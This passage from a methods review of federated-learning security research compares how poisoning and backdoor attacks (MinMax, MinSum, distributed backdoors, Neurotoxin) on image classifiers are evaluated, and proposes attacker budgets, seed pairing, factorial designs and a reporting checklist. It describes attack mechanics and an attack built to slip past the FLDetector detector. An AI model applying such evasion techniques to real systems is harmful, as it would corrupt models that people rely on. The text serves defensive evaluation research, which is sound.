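MinMax and MinSum look much weaker than random noise when clients have similar data, but they are the two strongest attacks in the table when clients have different data. Both use a malicious update that stays about as close to the honest updates as those are to each other, so the malicious update can be much more harmful when the honest ones are spread out. On CIFAR-10 the effect was smaller, and MinSum did not become the strongest attack.

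Part of the change may come from the learning rate, which Zhang and colleagues lowered for some defences when clients' data differed. The learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole shift in results for MinMax and MinSum, which is too large and too specific to those attacks, since random noise did less damage under the same change.

Differences between clients' data had no consistent effect on backdoor attacks. On MNIST, when each malicious client used the whole trigger, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 50.1% with similar data to 89.8% with different data. The ASR of the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) fell from 45.1% to 18.4%. An experiment that tests only one level of difference could therefore find the two attacks 5 percentage points apart or 71, depending on the level chosen.

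### Slow training and weak attacks

The slow-converging method in the survey is FedSGD, in which each client returns a single gradient computed on one batch of data. FedAvg clients train for longer before returning an update, so the model needs far fewer rounds. Khan and colleagues found that the Fang attack lowered an MNIST model's accuracy by 12 points over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD, but by only 2 points over 50 rounds of FedAvg.

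Their explanation is that fast training gives the attacker less time. If all 100 clients took part in every round, the 20 malicious ones sent 40,000 updates in the first case and 1,000 in the second. FedAvg's advantage holds for an operator who stops at 50 rounds, but it may shrink if the operator keeps training the model for as long as people use it.

The number of rounds explains only part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues ran both FedSGD and FedAvg for 500 rounds on MNIST, and most untargeted attacks still did more damage under FedSGD. (They call the second method FedOpt, but with their server learning rate of 1 it is the same as unweighted FedAvg.) When clients held similar data, reversed updates lowered accuracy by 45 points under FedSGD and 17 under FedAvg. But ALIE, an attack that makes many small changes within the normal range, lowered it by 8 points under FedSGD and 45 under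 FedAvg.

Most backdoors were also stronger under FedAvg, probably because longer local training gives malicious clients more time to train the trigger into the model. On MNIST, when clients held similar data, Neurotoxin's average ASR was 15.2% under FedSGD and 74.6% under FedAvg. Switching to FedAvg because it is faster, as Khan and colleagues recommend, can therefore make a defence look better against one kind of attack and worse against another.

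Khan and colleagues' point about weak attacks is better supported. In the last row of the Fashion-MNIST table, replacing the Fang attack with one that adjusts its strength in each round lowers accuracy from 59% to 51%. They also designed an attack on FLDetector that keeps malicious updates close to what the detector predicts. With 5% of clients malicious and FedSGD training on MNIST, FLDetector missed every malicious client and flagged 40% of the honest ones. These detection figures measure evasion, though, and an update that gets past the detector may do little harm.

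The two studies seem to disagree about which attacks are weak. Khan and colleagues count random noise and reversed updates among the naive attacks, but Zhang and colleagues rank them among the most effective untargeted ones. This is at least partly because Zhang and colleagues' ranking averages over 17 defences. Large, crude updates do great damage wherever a defence fails to remove them, which raises their average damage even if better defences stop them easily. Someone evaluating a single defence needs to find the attack that damages it most, so they should test both crude and tailored attacks.

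Averages across attacks can be unfair to defences too. FLTrust had the highest average accuracy against untargeted attacks on both datasets, but its server has a small clean dataset to compare updates with, which most of the other defences lack. Dao and colleagues assume the server has no clean data, because they think collecting it conflicts with the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. A fair ranking would list defences with clean data separately.

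FLPoison varies the number of malicious clients only in a smaller test on MNIST, using 5, 10 and 24 out of 50. Krum's average accuracy against untargeted attacks fell by about 35 points as the number rose from 5 to 24, while FLTrust's fell by about one. But Krum's guarantee covers at most 23 malicious clients here, so the last setting is just outside it.

### Errors in the code

Sometimes a mistake in the setup reverses a result. Dao and colleagues found that most attack code adds the trigger after normalising the image, but a real attacker can only change the image before the model's software processes it. Adding the trigger later can give it pixel values that no real image could have, which probably makes the attack look stronger than it is.

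They found another error in the code for 3DFed, an attack built to evade several defences. The code miscalculates the distances between groups of updates in DeepSight, one of the defences 3DFed was tested against. As a result, DeepSight detects far fewer malicious updates than it should, which makes 3DFed look better at evading it than it is.

Corrections need checking as well. The fix to A3FL, which limited poisoned inputs to values between 0 and 1 instead of −2 to 2, may itself be a mistake. Pixel values often run from 0 to 1, but researchers commonly normalise CIFAR-10 pictures by subtracting the average value and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives a range of roughly −2 to 2. If A3FL's code does this, the original limits were reasonable and the correction excluded values that ordinary pictures have. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that BackFed may contain errors, for example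 in where it places a trigger.

A paper's published settings may not reproduce its results, even without a bug. Khan and colleagues could not match FedRecover's reported accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with the original paper's learning rate, so they used a rate ten times higher.

The best protection is to reproduce a method's original result under its original settings before changing anything, as Qin and colleagues did when Neurotoxin seemed too weak. If the numbers match, the experimenter can change one setting at a time to see which one changes the result. For backdoors, it also helps to save a few triggered inputs exactly as the model receives them, convert them back into images and look at them.

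## How can attacks with different budgets be compared fairly?

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) got its reputation from an evaluation in which four malicious clients each trained on one piece of a trigger, while the baseline was a single client with the whole trigger. The four clients did better, and later papers credited this to splitting the trigger. But four clients also send more malicious updates than one, and that alone might have produced the same result.

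In their November 2026 review of 19 studies of distributed backdoors, Lian and colleagues found that none compared the distributed attack with one in which the same attackers all use the complete trigger. They also checked 15 papers that use DBA to test other attacks or defences. Four of these included an experiment in which the same number of attackers used the complete trigger, but none presented the result as a comparison with DBA.

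### Adding attackers or splitting the trigger?

Lian and colleagues then ran the comparison themselves. They used 100 clients, sampled ten per round, and started from a model trained without attackers. Four clients could be malicious, in three versions of the attack:

- one client attacks with the complete trigger
- all four attack with the complete trigger
- all four attack, each with one piece of the trigger

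Every version of the attack used the same clients, data and sampling sequence. Malicious clients attacked whenever the server sampled them during a 200-round window, which was followed by 100 rounds without attacks. Comparing one attacker with four, all using the complete trigger, shows the effect of adding attackers. Having the same four use pieces of the trigger instead shows the effect of splitting it.

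The whole project comprised 875 runs, including follow-up experiments. (Twenty of them stopped early because of an implementation error, and corrected runs replaced them.) These are some of the average changes in ASR, measured after the 100 clean rounds:

| Dataset and network | Adding three attackers | Splitting the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple fully connected network | +15.9 points | +2.5 points |
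| GTSRB (traffic signs), ResNet-18 | +12.5 | −1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +36.0 | −9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | +37.1 | −16.5 |

Adding attackers raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every seed of all 30 comparisons, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 points. The largest gain was in a test with 14 attackers; with four, the largest average gain was 64.6 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

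The range for splitting leaves out some much worse results. On small convolutional networks, with the pieces close together as in the original attack, the split trigger trailed the complete one by up to 56 points when malicious clients made only two passes over their data. Lian and colleagues chose two passes because they were enough for the complete trigger. When they tried two, four and six passes for each version, six worked best for both, and the split trigger no longer trailed. The range can reasonably leave out the results they retested, but they didn't retest a similar gap of about 63 points that appeared when they placed the pieces at the corners of the image. They also never retuned the single attacker, so some of the gain from adding attackers might come from tuning.

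Adding attackers also increases both the number of malicious clients and the number of updates they send. A smaller experiment, modelled on DBA's original one-shot test, helps to separate the two. In this test, attackers take turns sending one enlarged update each. After 100 clean rounds, the split attack was 8.5 points ahead of a single attacker who sent one update, which reproduced DBA's reported advantage. Four attackers with the complete trigger were 22.8 points ahead. But one attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four, so most of their advantage seems to come from the number of updates.

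The experiments cover only pixel patches on small images, and nearly all the comparisons above use FedAvg. The experiments also use only five seeds, so even if all five agree on which attack is stronger, a two-sided sign test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which misses the usual 5% threshold. This hardly matters for the effect of adding attackers, which is large and consistent. It matters more for splitting, where the largest gains came from follow-up experiments that the researchers designed after seeing the main results.

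### What an attacker spends

To make such comparisons explicit, Lian and colleagues describe an attacker's budget with five quantities:

- **K**, the number of malicious clients.
- **U**, the number of malicious updates they submit. With random sampling over T rounds, the expected number is M × n × T.
- **P**, the number of poisoned samples behind those updates. If every malicious client has d samples, this is U × d × p, counting a sample again each time a client uses it for a new update.
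- **Ω**, the total weight of the malicious updates in the aggregate. Under equal weighting, each adds 1/n.
- **Q**, the total number of trigger pixels in the poisoned samples.

Suppose two hypothetical attacks target a system with 100 clients, where the server samples ten clients per round and weights their updates equally. Both attackers control four clients with 500 samples each, poison 20% of those samples, and use a 24-pixel trigger. The first attacker waits for the server to sample its clients over 200 rounds, while the second has all four clients participate in each of five rounds.

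| | Spread-out attack | Concentrated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious share, M | 4% | 4% |
| Malicious clients, K | 4 | 4 |
| Malicious updates, U | 80 (expected) | 20 |
| Poisoned samples, P | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Total weight, Ω | 8 | 2 |
| Trigger pixels, Q | 192,000 | 48,000 |
| Rounds with an attacker | about 70 | 5 |
| Average malicious share of those rounds | about 11% | 40% |

Both papers would report M = 4% and p = 20%, but the spread-out attacker contributes four times as many updates, samples and pixels. If that attacker did better, nobody could tell whether the cause was its schedule or its extra updates.

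Extending the concentrated attack to 20 rounds would make all five budget quantities equal. Lian and colleagues did this in a version of their experiment where the four malicious clients took part in every round of a 20-round window. Sun and colleagues had matched their two schedules the same way in 2019.

Even then, the concentrated attacker would send 40% of the updates in each of 20 rounds, while the spread-out one would send an average of about 11% in each of 70 rounds. The number of malicious updates, U, equals the number of attacked rounds times the average number of malicious updates per attacked round. With U fixed, the experimenter can equalise the number of attacked rounds and the average per round only by giving both attackers much the same schedule, but the experiment is meant to compare different schedules.

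Splitting a trigger creates a similar conflict. If each client adds only a quarter of the trigger to the same samples, P stays the same but Q falls by three quarters. Lian and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, in which they put the complete trigger on a quarter as many samples. This made the number of pixels about equal but the number of poisoned samples unequal.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the choice between equal samples and equal pixels changed the result. At the end of the attack, the split trigger was 0.6 points behind with equal samples but 5.8 points ahead with equal pixels. After 100 clean rounds, it was 9.6 points behind with equal samples and 1.5 points behind with equal pixels. Equal samples make more sense if the attacker is limited by how much data it can poison. An attacker can use more pixels without needing more resources, so equal pixels mainly help to explain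 why one trigger works better than another.

The five quantities also leave out parts of an attacker's budget. Multiplying an update by ten doesn't change Ω, although it moves a plain average ten times as far. Extra passes over the same poisoned samples don't change P if it counts each sample once per update. K doesn't reflect the price of the clients, although Mozaffari and colleagues estimated that the prices of fake and compromised clients differ by a factor of 100. A fair comparison should therefore also state the scaling factor, the number of local passes and the kind of client.

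### A study with 36 combinations

Suppose a researcher wants to know how one backdoor attack performs against one defence as the attacker's choices vary. The system again has 100 clients and samples ten per round. The attack window lasts 300 rounds, and 300 clean rounds follow. The study combines:

- four malicious shares: 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%
- three poisoned-data ratios: 5%, 25% and 100%
- three schedules: malicious clients poison whenever the server samples them in the window, only in every tenth round, or only in the last 30 rounds

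Malicious clients train honestly outside their scheduled rounds. The two sparse schedules have the same expected number of malicious updates, so comparing them shows the effect of spacing. Poisoning every round covers the same period as poisoning every tenth round, but with ten times as many malicious updates. All three schedules end at about the same time, so their recovery periods are similar.

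Testing every combination of settings means 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, or 180 runs with five seeds. At 600 rounds each, that is 108,000 rounds and just over a million local training sessions. Five more runs without an attack, one per seed, provide the baseline for all 36 combinations. Testing three attacks against four defences in the same way would take 2,160 runs, not counting baselines.

Varying one factor at a time seems to take much less compute. The researcher would test a standard setting, then the three other values of M, the two other values of p and the two other schedules, for a total of eight combinations and 40 runs.

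The problem is that the effect of one choice can depend on another, which statisticians call an interaction. Lian and colleagues found a clear example when they moved the trigger's pieces from a compact block to the corners of the image. These are the average ASRs on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 after 100 clean rounds (the right-hand column follows from the changes they report):

| | Compact block | Corners |
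|---|---|---|
| Complete trigger | 53.2% | 55.5% |
| Split trigger | 43.6% | 72.1% |

Splitting the complete, compact trigger lowers the ASR by 9.6 points, while moving its pieces instead raises the ASR by 2.3 points. A researcher who tested each change alone would expect the two together to give an ASR of 45.9%. They actually give 72.1%, which the researcher would miss because the study would not include the combination.

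M, p and the schedule could also interact. For instance, Krum might easily reject heavily poisoned updates when a round has one malicious client, but not when malicious clients outnumber honest ones. Raising p would then weaken the attack at low M and strengthen it at high M.

An apparent interaction can also come from the limits of the scale. If an attack already succeeds 99% of the time, nothing can improve it by more than one percentage point. Lian and colleagues had this problem on Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-18, where every version exceeded 99%, so the test couldn't distinguish between layouts. A few trial runs will show whether the chosen values leave room for differences in both directions.

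### Cutting the number of runs

A researcher limited to 40 runs would do better to test every combination of the lowest and highest M, the lowest and highest p, and two schedules than to vary one factor at a time. Both designs require eight combinations, but only the first can reveal interactions between factors. Testing only the extremes can't show what happens at intermediate values, which matters for a defence such as FoolsGold, whose performance first improved and then got worse as M rose.

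Another option is to keep all the values but run only 12 of the 36 combinations. Each M appears once with each p, and the schedules rotate so that each M also appears once with each schedule. With five seeds, this takes 60 runs. However, an interaction between M and p can then look like an effect of the schedule. The design is useful for finding which factors to study further, but its results are weak evidence for a final conclusion.

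The researcher could also run all 36 combinations with one seed, then add seeds where the result is unclear or the conclusion depends on it. The final estimate should use only the new seeds, because a combination chosen for its striking first result will usually look less striking when repeated. Lian and colleagues chose settings with one seed and reported results from five others.

A single run can provide the ASR at the end of the attack and after 25, 50 and 100 clean rounds, which reduces computation without weakening the statistics.

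### Why compared runs should share seeds

A random seed determines which clients are malicious, what data they hold and when the server samples them. If a researcher runs two attacks with the same seed, subtracting one result from the other cancels much of this random variation.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out how much this helps. If two attacks' results have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ across seeds and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average difference over S shared seeds is:

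(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / S

With separate seeds, the term with ρ disappears. Suppose both standard deviations are 15 points and each attack is run with five seeds. The standard error of the difference is 9.5 points with separate seeds, and 4.2 points with shared seeds if ρ is 0.8. When the standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the effective number of runs by 1/(1 − ρ), so the ten paired runs in this example are as informative as 50 unpaired ones. Pairing makes no difference if ρ is zero, and makes the estimate noisier if ρ is negative.

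Sharma measured correlations from 0.68 to 0.99 in a simulated economy, which is little evidence about poisoning attacks. Lian and colleagues provide some direct evidence. On Fashion-MNIST with a small convolutional network, the ASR after 100 clean rounds had a standard deviation of 16.6 points with one attacker and 13.0 with four. If the two ASRs were unrelated, their differences would have a standard deviation of about 21 points. The five paired differences ranged from 52.3 to 68.9 points, so their standard deviation was at most about 9.

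Pairing helped much less in the comparison of split and complete triggers on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, where the five differences ranged from −26.2 to +4.3 points. Their standard deviation must have been at least about 10 points, compared with about 12 for unpaired runs. Sharing seeds is still worthwhile because it takes no extra effort, but researchers should check how much it helped before relying on a small number of runs.

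Runs that start with the same seed may still sample different clients. This happens if an attack draws extra random numbers from the generator that also picks clients. The code needs separate generators for dividing the data, choosing malicious clients, sampling clients and local training. The simplest approach is to save the client-sampling sequence to a file and reuse it. The sets of malicious clients should also be nested, so that those at M = 5% include the one at M = 1%. Otherwise, changing M also replaces the attacker's data.

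### How many seeds?

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends at least ten seeds and describes 30 as comfortable. Each run counts as one observation, even if it has 300 rounds and 10,000 test images, because all its measurements share the same malicious clients and sampling sequence. Treating these measurements as independent makes the uncertainty look far too small.

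If the paired differences between two attacks have a standard deviation of 10 points, and are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval extends this far on each side of the average:

| Seeds | Margin |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12.4 points |
| 10 | 7.2 points |
| 30 | 3.7 points |

Five seeds are therefore enough to detect most of the gains from adding attackers, but not a five-point difference between two good attacks. A sensible plan is to use five seeds for all 36 combinations, then repeat the few comparisons that support the main conclusion with at least ten new seeds. The researcher should choose those comparisons and the main measure before seeing the new results. With 36 tests at the 5% level, about two would look significant by chance even if there were no real effects.

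The crossed design recovers some precision because each schedule's effect is averaged over 12 combinations of M and p. But runs that share a seed are not independent, so the researcher should first calculate the effect within each seed and then compare the five results.

Experiments with a small share of malicious clients need the most random seeds. If one client among 100 is malicious and ten are sampled per round, the malicious client has a 10% chance of taking part in each round. Over 300 rounds it takes part 30 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 5. Anything from 20 to 40 appearances is normal, so one run could contain twice as much poisoning as another.

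The two sparse schedules are even noisier. They give this client only 30 chances to poison, so it poisons three times on average and never in 4% of runs. With five seeds, the chance that at least one run contains no poisoning is almost 20%. Such runs should be included in the average when estimating real risk, since a real attacker could be equally unlucky, but they don't help compare two attacks because neither attacker poisoned anything.

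The result at M = 1% also depends on the data of whichever client is malicious. Running the nine combinations at that share with 15 seeds instead of five would add 90 runs, for a total of 270. That is probably a better use of computing time than adding a fifth value of M.

### Three default designs

The 36-combination study maps how an attack behaves, but its values don't describe any particular system. A risk estimate needs realistic values, while a test of a defence's limits may need unrealistic ones. These are reasonable starting points for the three most common purposes:

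| | Risk in a cross-device system | Risk in a cross-silo system | Worst-case test of a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100,000 or more, at least 50 sampled per round | 20, all in every round | 50, all in every round |
| Malicious clients | 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% | 1, 2 and 3 | Several numbers up to the guaranteed limit, and one beyond it |
| Participation | Same random draw as honest clients | Every round from the start; separately, a break-in lasting 20 rounds | Every round |
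| Poisoned data, p | 5%, 25% and 100% | 10%, 50% and 100% | Whatever does most damage to this defence |
| Attacker's knowledge | The shared model and its own clients' data | The shared model and its own data | The defence and all honest updates |
| Repeats | 30 seeds at 0.01%, ten at higher shares | Each organisation malicious in turn | Ten seeds |

For the cross-device estimate, simulating a large population takes less compute than it might seem, because only the sampled clients train. With 50 clients per round and 1,500 rounds, the server receives 7.5 malicious updates on average at M = 0.01%, 75 at 0.1% and 750 at 1%. Finding a dataset with enough users is harder. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the average amount of data on a real device at 50 to 1,000 samples, so splitting a small dataset among 100,000 clients would give each one unrealistically little data.

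Cross-silo systems have no sampling noise, because one malicious hospital in a 500-round run sends exactly 500 updates. The result may still depend on which hospital is malicious, so with 20 hospitals, the experimenter can make each one malicious in turn and report the worst case as well as the average. If the real server weights hospitals by dataset size, the experiment should too, and the largest hospital may well be the most dangerous. A separate test should cover honest hospitals that receive poisoned records from a few patients or staff.

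The worst-case test checks whether a defence can be broken within its stated limits. With 50 updates per round, Krum's guarantee covers up to 23 malicious ones, so 1, 12, 23 and 24 would be suitable numbers to test. Fixing the number in each round keeps unlucky draws from pushing some rounds over the limit. The experimenter should tune the attack to each defence with equal effort, and try malicious updates of both ordinary and enlarged size.

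The attacker in this test knows and controls far more than a real one probably could. A defence that withstands the attack therefore has good evidence in its favour, but a failure doesn't show that phones or hospitals are in danger.

### What a paper should report

Many papers omit details that readers need to reconstruct an attacker's budget. Of the 15 papers using DBA that Lian and colleagues checked, four don't report how many clients carry out the attack, and eight don't report whether those clients are sampled randomly or take part on a forced schedule. Only one reports whether the attacking clients' updates are scaled.

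Lian and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for backdoors that involve several malicious clients:

- the number of attackers and how many actually took part in each round
- the budget (U, P, Ω and Q), and which parts of it the comparison holds equal
- a baseline in which the same attackers use the complete trigger in the same layout
- where the trigger's pieces are, and how long malicious clients train locally
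- the ASR for single pieces and for combinations of them
- the ASR after a period of clean rounds
- accuracy on ordinary inputs at every point where the paper reports an ASR
- how many malicious updates the defence let through
- whether any single piece still works after the defence

The items about pieces matter because split triggers produced a different kind of backdoor. In the main experiment, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's ASR in models trained on pieces, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. Researchers who test a defence only on the full trigger could miss a piece that still works, although this didn't happen with the three repair methods that Lian and colleagues tried.

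The number of malicious updates a defence accepts is useful alongside the ASR, but can't replace it. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust accepted about 64% of the complete-trigger updates, yet the ASR was only 21%, possibly because FLTrust also reduces the weight of updates it accepts. For defences that flag malicious clients, Dao and colleagues also measure how often they flag honest ones in rounds without an attacker. Most rounds in a large system have no attacker, so even a low rate of false alarms could discard many honest updates.

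Papers on untargeted attacks should report most of the same information, but with the loss in accuracy instead of the ASR. For any attack, a paper should also give the scaling factor, the FedAvg weights, the server's learning rate, and whether malicious clients share a dataset. It should report the number of seeds, the result for each seed, and how many settings the researchers tried for each attack and defence. Publishing the sampling sequence lets other researchers test a new attack under the same conditions.

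Most of this fits in a short paragraph. For the spread-out attack in the budget table, it might read: "Four of 100 clients were malicious and attacked whenever they were sampled during a 200-round window. The server sampled ten clients per round and weighted them equally, with a learning rate of 1. Each malicious client had its own 500 samples, poisoned 100 of them with a 24-pixel trigger, trained for two passes and did not scale its update. Across ten seeds, the server received 68 to 93 malicious updates per run. All attacks used the same seeds, malicious clients and sampling sequences, and we tried six settings for each attack."
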